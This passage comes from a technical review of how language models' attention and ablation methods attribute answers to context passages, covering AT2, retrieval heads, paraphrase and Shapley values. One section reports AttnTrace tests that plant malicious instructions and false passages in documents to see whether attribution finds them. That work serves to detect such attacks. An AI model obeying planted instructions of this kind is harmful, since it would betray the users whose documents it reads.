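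AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients on both models. It performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each answer from many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. The results are again in bar charts without printed values, so this comparison can't be more exact. Coefficients trained only on single-token sources also worked when the sources were whole sentences.

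Two of the examples in the appendix show how uneven the match can be for individual answers. Both come from Phi-3.5-mini, and the appendix shows every sentence that scores at least a fifth of the maximum. For a summary of an opinion piece about Hillary Clinton, AT2 and a surrogate fitted from 256 ablations each selected five sentences, with three in common. Averaged attention selected three, one of which the surrogate also selected. The other example is a HotpotQA question about whether *Life* and *Strictly Slots* were both monthly magazines in 1998. The surrogate selected about eight sentences and AT2 about twenty, including several on Japanese manga magazines and two on a listings guide to Leeds. However, AT2's selection, unlike the surrogate's, included the sentence that gives *Life*'s publication schedule.

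AT2 also works on a model's own reasoning. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They treated parts of that reasoning as sources, along with any text in the prompt. On reading-comprehension and opinion questions, AT2 again beat averaged attention and roughly matched the surrogates.

### The circularity objection

AT2's training objective is almost the same as the measure used to evaluate it. Training maximizes a correlation between summed scores and the results of random ablations, and the LDS is a rank correlation between the same two things. The top-5 drop is also an ablation effect. Because of this overlap, AT2's results may not show that attention contained the information about influential sources all along and that averaging merely lost it.

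Testing on held-out data addresses part of this objection, because about a thousand fixed numbers can't store the effects of sentences in articles that weren't in the training data. When AT2 scores a new prompt, its formula distinguishes sources only by the attention they receive. If the scores predict ablation effects on new prompts, the attention weights must contain information about those effects.

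Some of that information could just reflect sentence length. A long sentence usually attracts more total attention than a short one, and removing it may matter more because it contains more information. But averaged attention also benefits from length and still did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so length alone is unlikely to explain AT2's success.

If ablation mismeasures a source's influence, as when deleting one sentence changes whom "he" refers to, AT2 learns to predict the mismeasurement, and testing on held-out data can't reveal the error. AT2's agreement with ablation also gives no extra reason to trust ablation, because AT2 learned from it. Agreement between two independent measures would give some reason to trust both.

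A large coefficient means that a head's attention helps to predict which sources matter, but not that the head carries their content into the answer. A head could attend to the year in passage 2 at the right moment while a different head copies it. AT2 would still be just as useful for attribution, but it would be wrong to describe the first head as part of the cause.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also tested AT2 in a way that doesn't depend on ablation effects. For 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most of the passages in a prompt are irrelevant, they kept only the passages with the highest scores and had the model answer again. They then measured the overlap between the model's final answer and the correct one. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with averaged attention or with surrogates fitted from 32 ablations.

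This result shows that AT2 finds useful passages, which isn't quite the same as finding influential ones. If a misleading passage caused a wrong answer, a faithful score would rank it high and pruning would keep it. Trinh and colleagues propose checking both whether the top sources are enough for a correct answer and whether the model fails without them, because repeated information can make a source sufficient but unnecessary. This test covers only one of those two checks.

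### Coefficients from one task used on another

AT2 is more practical if it can be trained once and used on all kinds of questions, so Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry trained a second version on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions and responses, keeping only the examples that included a source text. It did about as well on the four test datasets as versions trained on them.

*AttnTrace* is more doubtful about this. It suggests that the important heads may depend on the task, and offers this as one reason for AT2's mixed results in the *AttnTrace* experiments. These used the published AT2 code with Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well each method found text planted by an attacker. In three datasets, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into a long document and split the document into 100-word pieces. In the other three, they wrote five false passages for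 each question and added them to the collection being searched. Each method then picked five pieces or passages, and the table gives the share of picks that were malicious.

| Planted text | Dataset | Averaged attention | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Instructions | NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| False passages | Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 |
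| False passages | HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| False passages | MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 |

AT2 was clearly better at finding instructions but clearly worse at finding false passages, which are closer to ordinary RAG. This tests AT2 independently but doesn't replicate the original result, because it doesn't measure ablation effects. Only 17% to 34% of the texts that leave-one-out picked were malicious, presumably because removing any one of five similar texts doesn't change the model's answer. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would therefore have failed this test.

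The reversal may also have a simpler explanation than the choice of heads, because the two methods treat source length differently. *AttnTrace* divides its version of averaged attention by the number of tokens in a source, whereas AT2, as originally defined, sums the attention on all its tokens. The difference hardly matters when every source is 100 words long. But if the false passages were shorter than the genuine ones around them, AT2 would have ranked them too low. Dividing AT2's scores by length would test this.

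The best evidence on transfer comes from images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea, in a method called VSTREAM, to four models that reason about images. A separate vision model first divides each image into regions, typically 16 to 128, which serve as the sources. VSTREAM then fits one weight per head, using the effects of 32 random maskings of regions in each of 2,000 examples.

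The trained weights had an average LDS of 0.70 to 0.72 on the four models, compared with 0.40 or 0.41 for averaged attention. Averaged attention was only slightly better than random scores, which got about 0.30. Masking each region in turn and using the measured effects as scores gave 0.72, so the trained weights did nearly as well as real ablations in about a seventieth of the time.

For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the researchers also trained the weights on one task category at a time and tested them on all five: mathematics, science, documents, code and general pictures. The LDS was 0.70 to 0.74 on the category used for training and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. For instance, weights trained on mathematical diagrams scored 0.54 on scanned documents. When the weights were trained on a mixture of all five categories, the LDS averaged 0.72.

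The importance of a head therefore depends on the task to some extent, as *AttnTrace* suggests. This is compatible with the good results from training on Dolly 15k, a mix of tasks including summarization, information extraction and question answering. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry didn't train on one of their test datasets and evaluate on another, so their experiment supports training on varied examples but doesn't show that coefficients learned from news summaries would work for questions about contracts. However, even the worst mismatch in the image experiments beat averaged attention, so a change of task alone is less likely to explain why AT2 did worse than averaged attention in the false-passage test.

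In the image experiments, weights trained on 1,000 examples instead of 2,000 still reached about 95% of the performance of weights trained on 10,000, so half of AT2's training runs may be unnecessary. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network of about 295,000 parameters raised the share of variation in ablation effects that the scores explained only from 65% to 67%. Most of the remaining third probably cannot be recovered from average attention per region, however the heads are combined.

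VSTREAM learned only from examples the model had answered correctly, and *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* warns that the method's scores may be less accurate for faulty reasoning. That is a serious limitation for tracing errors, such as the year that came from the wrong passage in the library example.

At least three groups besides the original one, including Yan and colleagues, have tested trained head weights. The two that measured ablation effects both found a large improvement over averaging.

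### Where the useful heads lie

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found no consistent pattern in where the informative heads are. If there were one, it would be possible to average the heads in those locations and skip the training. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini, but spread more evenly over all layers in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. The concentration in Phi may help explain why plain averaging does so badly on that model, since the many heads in its early and late layers would add mostly noise, but with so few models this is only a plausible guess.

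Heads within a layer can also differ, so choosing the right layer isn't enough. In an example from *RCStat* (2025), one head in layer 15 attended precisely to the number needed for the answer, while another attended mostly to irrelevant tokens. The average over the layer's heads highlighted the number along with several unrelated tokens.

The size of a head's coefficient is also an unreliable guide to its importance. A head that puts 95% of its attention on the first token of the prompt needs a large coefficient for the remaining 5% to noticeably affect AT2's predictions. If two heads always attend to the same tokens, AT2 can split their combined coefficient between them in any proportion without changing its predictions.

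Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looked for the relevant heads from the other direction, by removing text first and then examining what changed inside the model. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time, as leave-one-out does. But instead of the probability of the token that the model wrote, it compares the whole distribution over next tokens with and without the sentence. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

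JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common. If removing passage 2 lowers the probability of "2013" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of "2011" from 0.04 to 0.6, the JSD at that position is about 0.33 bits (treating all other tokens as a single token). A sentence's score is the sum of the JSDs at all positions in the answer. Like an attention score, this score can't be negative, so passage 1 would get a small positive score even though removing it makes "2013" more probable.

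Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether the sentence these scores ranked highest was the one annotators had marked as evidence. The scores were about 10.7% more accurate on average than ContextCite and two other methods. The comparison didn't include AT2 or averaged attention, and annotators marked which sentences supported the answer rather than which influenced it, so the result isn't evidence about which of the methods best predicts ablation effects.

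They removed the top-scoring sentence, converted the output of each head and each feed-forward block directly into token probabilities, and measured how much those probabilities changed. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, the largest changes were mainly in heads in the higher layers and feed-forward blocks in the middle and higher layers. Feed-forward blocks have no attention weights, so AT2 can account for their contribution only indirectly, through the coefficients of the heads that feed them.

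These late heads don't match the middle layers that AT2 found in Phi-3.5-mini, or those that *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes as contributing most to its scores. Both the models and the measurements differ. AT2 selects heads whose attention points to the right source, while Li, Chen and colleagues look for heads whose output changes when the source is removed. A middle-layer head might fetch the year, and a later one might turn it into a prediction. Converting each head's output directly into token probabilities probably also favors late heads, because fewer layers remain to transform their output.

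Switching heads off tests whether they affect the answer, which coefficients can't establish. When Li, Chen and colleagues masked the ten heads with the highest scores, the responses changed by an average JSD of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. Results for the random sets varied widely (a spread of 0.76), so some of them probably changed the responses about as much as the top ten did.

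Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found a sharper contrast, using heads selected on a different task. They used artificial prompts that varied only the number and order of two symbols, and selected heads whose removal erased the effect of the counts on the model's answer. They then switched off eight of these heads while the model read reports in ordinary language and judged which of two claims more of them supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of the same size from the same layers. At least some heads that help a model weigh evidence therefore do so in very different prompts. However, the researchers chose these heads by testing how their removal affected the answer, and a head with a large AT2 coefficient has not passed that test.

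## Copied answers and reworded answers

Attention scores and ablation effects should agree most when the model copies a word from a passage. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on "2013" in passage 2 just before the model writes the year, and the head's output makes that word more probable. Removing a source changes the head's output by a × (V_S − V_R). Both factors are large here because the weight a is close to 1 and what the head reads from "2013" differs greatly from what it would read from most other words. The main exception is a repeated fact, since the head could get the same year from passage 4 if passage 2 were missing.

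### Heads that copy

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) named heads that copy in this way "retrieval heads". To find these heads, they hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the hidden sentence could answer. One such sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

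A head copies a token if its largest attention weight is on a token in the hidden sentence and the model then writes that same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copies, so a head that copies nine of the sentence's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, varying the sentence, its position and the length of the surrounding text (from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens).

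A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads in the tested models, which came from four families, met this threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. The few heads that copy often therefore have very little effect on an average over all heads.

Disabling these heads lowered accuracy far more than disabling random ones. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts, accuracy on the hidden-sentence test was 63.6% without the top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7% without 20 random heads. With more than 50 retrieval heads disabled, accuracy fell below 50%. Some answers left out part of the hidden sentence, such as the sandwich, and others were fluent but made up.

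Wu and colleagues also had Mistral 7B answer questions about recent news articles, chosen so that the model couldn't know the answers from training. The score for overlap with the correct answer was 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads disabled and 32.3 with 100 disabled. When the same numbers of random heads were disabled, the scores were 56.7 and 55.4.

These results show that copied answers depend on the heads that attend to the copied text. Wu and colleagues disabled heads and left the text in place, so they didn't test whether attention scores agree with the effects of removing text. In the hidden-sentence test, the scores and effects would agree largely because of how the test was designed. The researchers checked that the model couldn't answer from memory or from the surrounding text, so removing the hidden sentence would remove the answer, and they selected heads that attend to that sentence.

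Some later work, such as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), still uses the same copying test to find retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, instead selects heads by their attention with respect to the query, using a few examples from realistic tasks. This method doesn't require the answer to repeat any words of the text.

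### Removing the text behind a copied span

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, compared attention with ablation on answers that mostly quote their sources. They used two question-answering datasets, QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, and scored short spans whose wording depended on the context. For each token in a span, they averaged the attention weights across all heads in one middle layer and kept the two prompt tokens with the most attention. They then removed the source with the highest total and measured how much the span's log-probability fell.

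| How the removed source was chosen | QuoteSum, Qwen2 7B | QuoteSum, Llama 2 7B | VERI-GRAN, Qwen2 7B | VERI-GRAN, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Attention from the span | 4.08 | 5.96 | 2.39 | 4.51 |
| Attention from the span and related words | 6.17 | 8.13 | 3.48 | 5.76 |
| By trying every source | 6.41 | 8.49 | 4.03 | 6.60 |

Attention from the span alone achieved only 59% to 70% of the largest possible drop, even though copying should be the easy case. Adding attention from grammatically related words in the same sentence raised this to 86% to 96%. For the word "one" in "The company earned one million dollars in 2012", the related words include "company", "earned" and "2012".

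Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model not yet having written "2012", which would identify the right passage, when it writes "one". This can't fully explain the improvement, because the span's ablation effect also depends only on the text before it. The related words probably help because they tend to come from the same passage, so their combined attention outweighs stray attention on punctuation and other uninformative tokens.

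Attention from another model can work as well as attention from the model that wrote the answer. When Llama 2 read Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, its attention led to a drop of 6.18, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own attention. For copied text, attention may therefore agree with ablation largely because both identify the passage with the matching words, which another model can find just as well. Ding and colleagues leave more heavily reworded answers to future work.

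### The shortest field goal

In the earlier football example, averaging hides a copying head. Phi-3.5-mini wrote two sentences when asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The first gave the answer, 21 yards, and the second listed all three distances as 27, 21 and 25 yards. The attention patterns described earlier are for the second sentence, where one head attended to the three numbers and two attended to unrelated words.

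For that sentence, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry found that averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and a surrogate fitted to 256 ablations gave high scores to tokens related to the sentence.

Even this sentence is only partly copied. The model had to count the field goals to write that the kicker made three. Deleting any one of the distances from the report should make "three" less probable, although no single token in the report contains that number. The model could have copied the "21" in the list from the report or from the first sentence of its own answer, so it can still copy the number if one deletes it from the report.

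To choose the shortest distance in the first sentence, the model has to compare 21 with 27 and 25, not just copy a number. Deleting 27 from the report leaves 21 as the shortest, so 27 should have a leave-one-out effect close to zero. But the model had to consider 27 to rule it out, and a head that compares the distances may give it plenty of attention. Attention and ablation would then disagree even if both worked as intended. Changing 27 to 17 would reveal that the answer depends on this number, because 17 would be the shortest distance.

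Copying heads can still matter for such answers if the model writes out its working. When Mistral 7B solved school arithmetic problems step by step, disabling 100 retrieval heads lowered its accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, while disabling 100 random heads lowered it to 21.3%. In the failures that Wu and colleagues show, the model misread or invented quantities given in the question, such as the price of a pair of shoes. A final answer may therefore be calculated while the steps leading to it contain copied numbers, so attention scores and ablation effects could agree more closely for one than for the other.

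### When the words change

Passage 4 says that hundreds of people queued for the reopening. Suppose the model rewords this as "The reopening drew a large crowd." No word in the passage corresponds exactly to "crowd". The idea comes from "hundreds", "people" and "queued" together, and deleting any one of them leaves enough to suggest a crowd. Each word may therefore have a small ablation effect, even if deleting the whole passage has a large one.

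Attention can also be spread out, or fall on a word that contributes little by itself. Early layers may combine the meanings of the three words in a later token, such as the full stop, just as they might copy the year into a word of the question. The full stop would then get a high attention score, but deleting it would have little effect because the early layers could combine the meanings in another token. If the source is the whole passage, all its tokens count toward the same total, so this is a problem only if the meaning has moved outside the passage.

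*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence for a small-scale version of this. It reports two largely separate sets of copying heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied. Concept heads attend to the last token of the next word, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into three tokens, its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

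Feucht and colleagues then disabled each set of heads in turn. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 became worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and paraphrased the rest.

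Attention can therefore still point to the original word when a model replaces it with a synonym or translation, as long as the attention score includes the concept heads. The copying test would miss heads used only for such replacements, because it requires the model to write the same token that the head attends to. A score built only from retrieval heads could then work well for quotations but poorly for paraphrases.

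Wu and colleagues report that retrieval heads also take part in paraphrasing, but they support this with only a couple of examples. In one, they asked a model to paraphrase a sentence about the waters of "Virelia's Crescent Lake". The model wrote about a waterfall in an invented place when 100 retrieval heads were disabled, but produced a recognizable paraphrase when 100 random heads were disabled instead. A paraphrase of that sentence still has to copy the lake's name, so the failure doesn't show that the heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues disabled far fewer heads, and their model kept the meaning and lost only the exact words.

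### Answers that share no words with the evidence

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) come closest to measuring the contrast between copied and reworded answers in *Citation Failure in LLMs*. They gave models 20 passages, one of which contained the evidence for the answer. In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase from that passage, while in BoolQ it is "yes" or "no", which the passage almost never contains. The table shows how often the evidence passage was among the two highest-scoring passages, counting only questions that the model answered correctly. Picking two passages at random would include it 10% of the time.

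| Model | SQuAD, averaged attention | BoolQ, averaged attention | BoolQ, AT2 | BoolQ, query-focused heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.2% | 85.2% | 65.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 88.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.5% | 49.4% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 29.0% | 96.0% | 67.3% |

Averaged attention almost always identified the source of a copied phrase, but it did much worse on yes-or-no answers, especially in the Qwen models. The question comes after the passages in these prompts, so a model can compare the two while it processes the question. It may then have little need to attend to the passage again when it generates "yes". AT2 and Zhang and colleagues' query-focused heads made up much of this difference, so some heads still attend to the right passage when the model answers.

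The standard here is the passage that contains the evidence, whether or not the model used it, so this test doesn't measure agreement with ablation. That matters for AT2's result on Llama-3.2-1B, because this model answered only 55% of the BoolQ questions correctly in the same study's citation tests, little better than chance. If many of its correct answers were guesses, the evidence passage had little effect on them, and a method trained to predict ablation effects should give that passage a low score.

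"Yes" is also an unusual rewording because it is a single word that could answer thousands of questions. A paraphrase usually keeps some of the passage's names and numbers, so attention scores could identify the passage at any of several words. The drop from SQuAD to BoolQ is therefore probably larger than the drop from a quotation to an ordinary paraphrase would be.

### Summaries

A summary sentence often condenses several source sentences, but it can also consist largely of copied phrases, so summaries are not always a good test of rewording. In the AT2 paper's example about the arrested gambling-firm director, Llama-3.1-8B's summary repeats phrases such as "signed Harry Redknapp to star in its adverts" word for word. The surrogate fitted from 256 ablations still marked text in about eleven places in the article for a single summary sentence, though some of these places repeated the same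 facts. When the same model copied the phrase "as well as to Belgium" to answer a question about an airport, the surrogate marked only that phrase. AT2 and averaged attention also marked it, along with other text.

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, measured how often one source sentence is enough to predict the next token of a summary. They used versions of BART, an older model, trained to summarize news. They gave it each sentence of an article on its own and recorded the probability it assigned to the next token. On CNN DailyMail, three-quarters of the tokens had a probability of at least 0.95 given the best single sentence. On XSum, where the one-sentence summaries are more heavily rewritten, three-quarters had a probability of at least 0.69.

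Most words in a CNN DailyMail summary may thus each depend on one article sentence, even when the summary sentence draws on several. The good results for averaged attention on that dataset with Llama-3-8B are weak evidence of how well it works on reworded answers. However, BART learned its style from the dataset's summaries, and a general chat model may reword more.

Xu and Durrett also give an example of a reworded name with one clear source. BART began a summary with "David Cameron", although the printed extract of the article mentions only "the prime minister". A gradient-based attribution method traced "Cameron" to that phrase. In the same summary, the model seemed to draw "mayoral" from a loose combination of information rather than any one place. Because two words in one sentence can differ this much, a single score for the whole sentence mixes easy and hard cases.

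Buchmann and Gurevych had another model judge whether the two highest-scoring paragraphs of a long government report supported each sentence of its summary. For Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, the judge accepted 75.1% of the sentences with averaged attention and about the same share with AT2. For Qwen3-8B's summaries, it accepted 64.4% with averaged attention and 71% to 74% with AT2. A simple method based on shared words scored 61% to 67% on the Qwen summaries, about as well as averaged attention. Repeated words could therefore account for much of averaged attention's score on those summaries.

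### A head chosen for meaning

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 submission on OpenReview, a site for reviewing research papers, replaces the copying test with one based on meaning. It splits an answer into clauses and uses a separate language model to find the evidence sentence closest in meaning to each clause. A head's score rises when the token it attends to most falls within that sentence, whether or not the wording matches. The score falls when the head concentrates on one sentence but no evidence matches the clause. The method keeps only the head with the best score over 200 example prompts, half in English and half in Chinese.

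To cite sources for a new answer, the method adds up this head's attention to each sentence and cites those that receive the most, unless the attention is too spread out. On four models, its citations scored 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines how well they support the answer with how relevant they are. Matching answers to sources by meaning alone scored 65.8 to 68.2. On summaries of government reports, the single head scored 86.7 to 91.1. Averaging the ten best heads instead of using only the top one lowered one model's overall score from 82.7 to 81.2.

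In these tests, GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported the statement. The experiments don't remove the cited text to see whether the answer becomes less probable, so the scores measure support, not influence. The method also selects its head for attending to sentences that resemble the answer, which favors supporting text. A head could do this well even if the model answered from memory. The main results don't include a head chosen by the copying test, so they don't show how much changing the test helped. The paper's limitations section describes a different project, on merging fine-tuned models, which is another reason to wait for a corrected version.

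### A test by word overlap

None of the comparisons between attention and ablation described so far reports separate results for copied and reworded statements. The expectation that agreement is better for copied text therefore rests on how the heads work and on indirect evidence, mainly the gap between SQuAD and BoolQ. A direct test would be fairly simple:

1. Collect answers and summaries from several models, and split them into sentences.
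2. For each sentence, use leave-one-out to find the source with the largest effect, then compute the share of the sentence's words that also appear in that source.
3. Sort the sentences into groups by this share, for example below 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and above 75%.
4. Compare the LDS of averaged attention, AT2 and a surrogate fitted to each answer across the groups.

Step 2 chooses the source by ablation because choosing it by attention would favor cases where attention had already found matching words. The surrogate shows how well any set of additive scores could do. If its LDS also falls for reworded sentences, part of the problem is that the sources don't combine linearly. If only averaged attention gets worse, the information is still in the individual heads. If AT2 also gets worse but the surrogate does not, attention weights, at least when combined linearly, contain less information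 about reworded text.

Copied sentences probably also contain more names and numbers than reworded ones, and the model is less able to guess these, so removing their source has a larger effect that is easier to detect. One could control for this by having the model state each fact twice, once as a quotation and once in its own words, and comparing the two scores. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry already scored each sentence of an answer separately, so if they kept those results, they could sort the sentences into copied and reworded with no new ablations except those needed for step 2.

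## Answers that rest on several passages

An answer can rest on several passages in three ways. The passages may repeat the same fact, each may supply a different fact the answer needs, or a statement may follow from something the model wrote earlier in its answer, which came from a passage. In each case, a single score per passage leaves something out, and even two ablation methods can give very different scores.

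### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both state the fact in the answer. Removing only one doesn't lower the answer's log-probability, because the model can rely on the other. Removing both lowers it by 5, which makes the answer about 150 times less probable.

Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of 0 each, the same as an irrelevant passage.

A linear surrogate fitted to all four subsets, without ContextCite's penalty on large weights, gives A and B a weight of 2.5 each. In this fit, a passage's weight is the average log-probability over the subsets that contain it minus the average over those that don't. If we set the log-probability with the full context to 0, the subsets with A average 0. The subsets without A average −2.5, since the log-probability is 0 with B alone and −5 with neither passage. (ContextCite fits logits instead, but the averaging works the same way.)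 The surrogate correctly predicts that removing both passages lowers the log-probability by 5, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 2.5.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it, is also 2.5. To calculate it, one starts with an empty context, adds the passages one at a time, and records how much each raises the log-probability of the answer. A passage's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders. If A comes first, A gains 5 and B gains 0, and if B comes first, the gains are reversed. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the general formula:

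φ(s) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R with s) − v(R)]

The sum runs over every set R of passages that doesn't include s. n is the total number of passages, |R| is the number in R, and v(R) is the value of the context R, here the log-probability of the original answer. Shapley values always add up to the gain from the whole context, which is 5 in this case.

The surrogate weight and the Shapley value agree for two copies of a fact but not for more. With n copies, each has a Shapley value of 5/n. Its surrogate weight is 5/2ⁿ⁻¹, because a copy matters only when the coin tosses have deleted all the others. With five copies, the Shapley value is 1 and the surrogate weight is about 0.3.

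Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a surrogate estimates Shapley values if its fit gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly full contexts. They tried this, but the sources they found with ContextCite's equal weighting had larger effects, especially when there were few ablations. Exact Shapley values need a run for every subset, which means 16 runs for the four library passages and more than 10²⁹ for a page of 98 sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat retrieved documents as independent, because documents found for the same query tend to overlap.

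An attention head might give passages A and B a weight of 0.4 each and spread the other 0.2 over the rest of the prompt. Removing A raises the weight on B to 0.67, so the total weight on the fact falls only from 0.8 to 0.67. By the formula for removing a source, removing A changes the head's output a sixth as much as removing both passages does.

### Which score is right

The right score for A depends on the question. It is 0 if A's publisher withdraws it and one wants to know whether the model would still give the same answer. To check whether the model's mistake came from an error that A and B share, one has to remove both passages, and the relevant number is 5.

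A score of 2.5 each makes sense for dividing credit, for example if a search company pays the publishers whose pages it uses. *MaxShapley* (2025) does this by splitting an answer into key points and having a language model rate how well each source supports each point. On each point, a group of sources counts only as much as its best member, so two equally good copies share the credit. Because the calculation uses these ratings, it credits sources for supporting the answer, which may differ from influencing it.

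Masking A, B or both cannot show which passage the model read, as Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Fact, Many Places*. They separate this question from whether a passage is necessary and whether the answer depends on the fact. A model that reads only A, but would use B if A were missing, could have the same ablation effects as one that reads both. Attention might distinguish them, with weights of 0.8 on A and 0 on B in the first model and 0.4 on each in the second. In that case, a disagreement with ablation would not be evidence against the attention score.

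Researchers can find out which passage a model used if the passages give different answers. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes tests with two passages that both contradict what the model learned in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that a score based on selected attention heads was the best method for identifying the passage used. In long contexts, attention-based scores did better when the answer came from the later passage, and ablation did better when it came from the earlier one. This pattern persisted when the order of the passages changed. Position alone could therefore make the two kinds of score disagree, at least when passages conflict.

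### How often facts repeat

Yuan and colleagues checked whether the facts needed to answer questions about long documents with text, tables and charts appeared more than once. In one dataset, each question came with 15 quotes that a search had selected. For 28% of the questions, a quote outside the official evidence supplied a required fact by itself. In another dataset, 54% of the questions about financial reports had a required fact repeated elsewhere in the document, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. Anthropic's Claude annotated the data. Two people checked a sample and found that most of its errors were missed repeats, so the true rates may be higher.

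The researchers then masked the evidence in six-page inputs that contained another copy of the required fact. They tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each on the 25 to 32 questions it had answered correctly. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the official evidence but became wrong when they masked every known copy. Leave-one-out would therefore miss the dependence on the document for about half of the answers.

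Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models, Qwen3-4B. When the document stated a fact only once, the official evidence had an average rank of 2.7. When there were copies, its average rank fell to 13.0 and its score was about a third as large. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of the single passage for an unrepeated fact, so the surrogate had split the credit among the copies, as in the worked example.

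One remedy is to treat all copies of a fact as a single source. A and B together have an ablation effect of 5 and an attention weight of 0.8, so both scores rank the fact highly. Finding the copies is the hard part. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for them and check each candidate. Masking what it found had 78% of the additional effect of masking every annotated copy. Masking every block that contained the same key number or phrase removed the answer at least as well, but covered three times the area.

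Removing one of several copies of a passage may still change the answer, because repetition itself can influence a model. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models documents that all opposed their initial answer to a controversial yes-or-no question. Rewordings of a single document changed 69.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, compared with 62.9% for distinct documents. The other three models showed the same pattern. The worked example therefore probably fits a plain date better than a disputed claim.

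Naphade also prompted Llama-3.1-70B to pick the document whose removal would change its answer most. The model's choice had the largest leave-one-out effect for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Part of the mismatch may come from overlap between documents, because when several support the same point, small differences determine which has the largest effect.

### Passages that the answer needs together

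One HotpotQA question asks for an artist who released a solo album in 2011 and has also worked with the band King Crimson. Llama-3-70B answered Steven Wilson, whose album was *Grace for Drowning*. One passage gives the album's release date, and another lists King Crimson among the artists Wilson has worked with. ContextCite scored the sentence with the release date 7.96, the sentence about King Crimson 5.17, and a third sentence, which names Wilson as the album's artist, 4.88.

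In the extreme case, the answer is no more probable with one passage than with neither. Suppose the ablation effect is 5 whether we remove A, B, or both. The single effects then add up to 10, twice the joint effect, because the conclusion needs both passages, and once one is gone, removing the other has no further effect. The table compares this case with repeated facts and with passages that contribute separately.

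| | Both state the same fact | Separate contributions | Answer needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cost of removing A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from adding A to an empty context | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Surrogate weight of A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value of A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The surrogate and the Shapley value give the same scores in all three columns, so the scores don't show whether the passages repeat or complete each other. With two passages, the Shapley value of A is the average of the drop from removing A and the gain from adding it to an empty context. The surrogate's errors do differ, because its prediction for the full context is 1.25 too high if the passages repeat a fact, 1.25 too low if the answer needs both, and exactly right if they contribute separately.

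The Wilson question probably falls between these extremes. Without the sentence about King Crimson, the model might still answer "Wilson" because of the 2011 album, or because its training data covered his work with the band.

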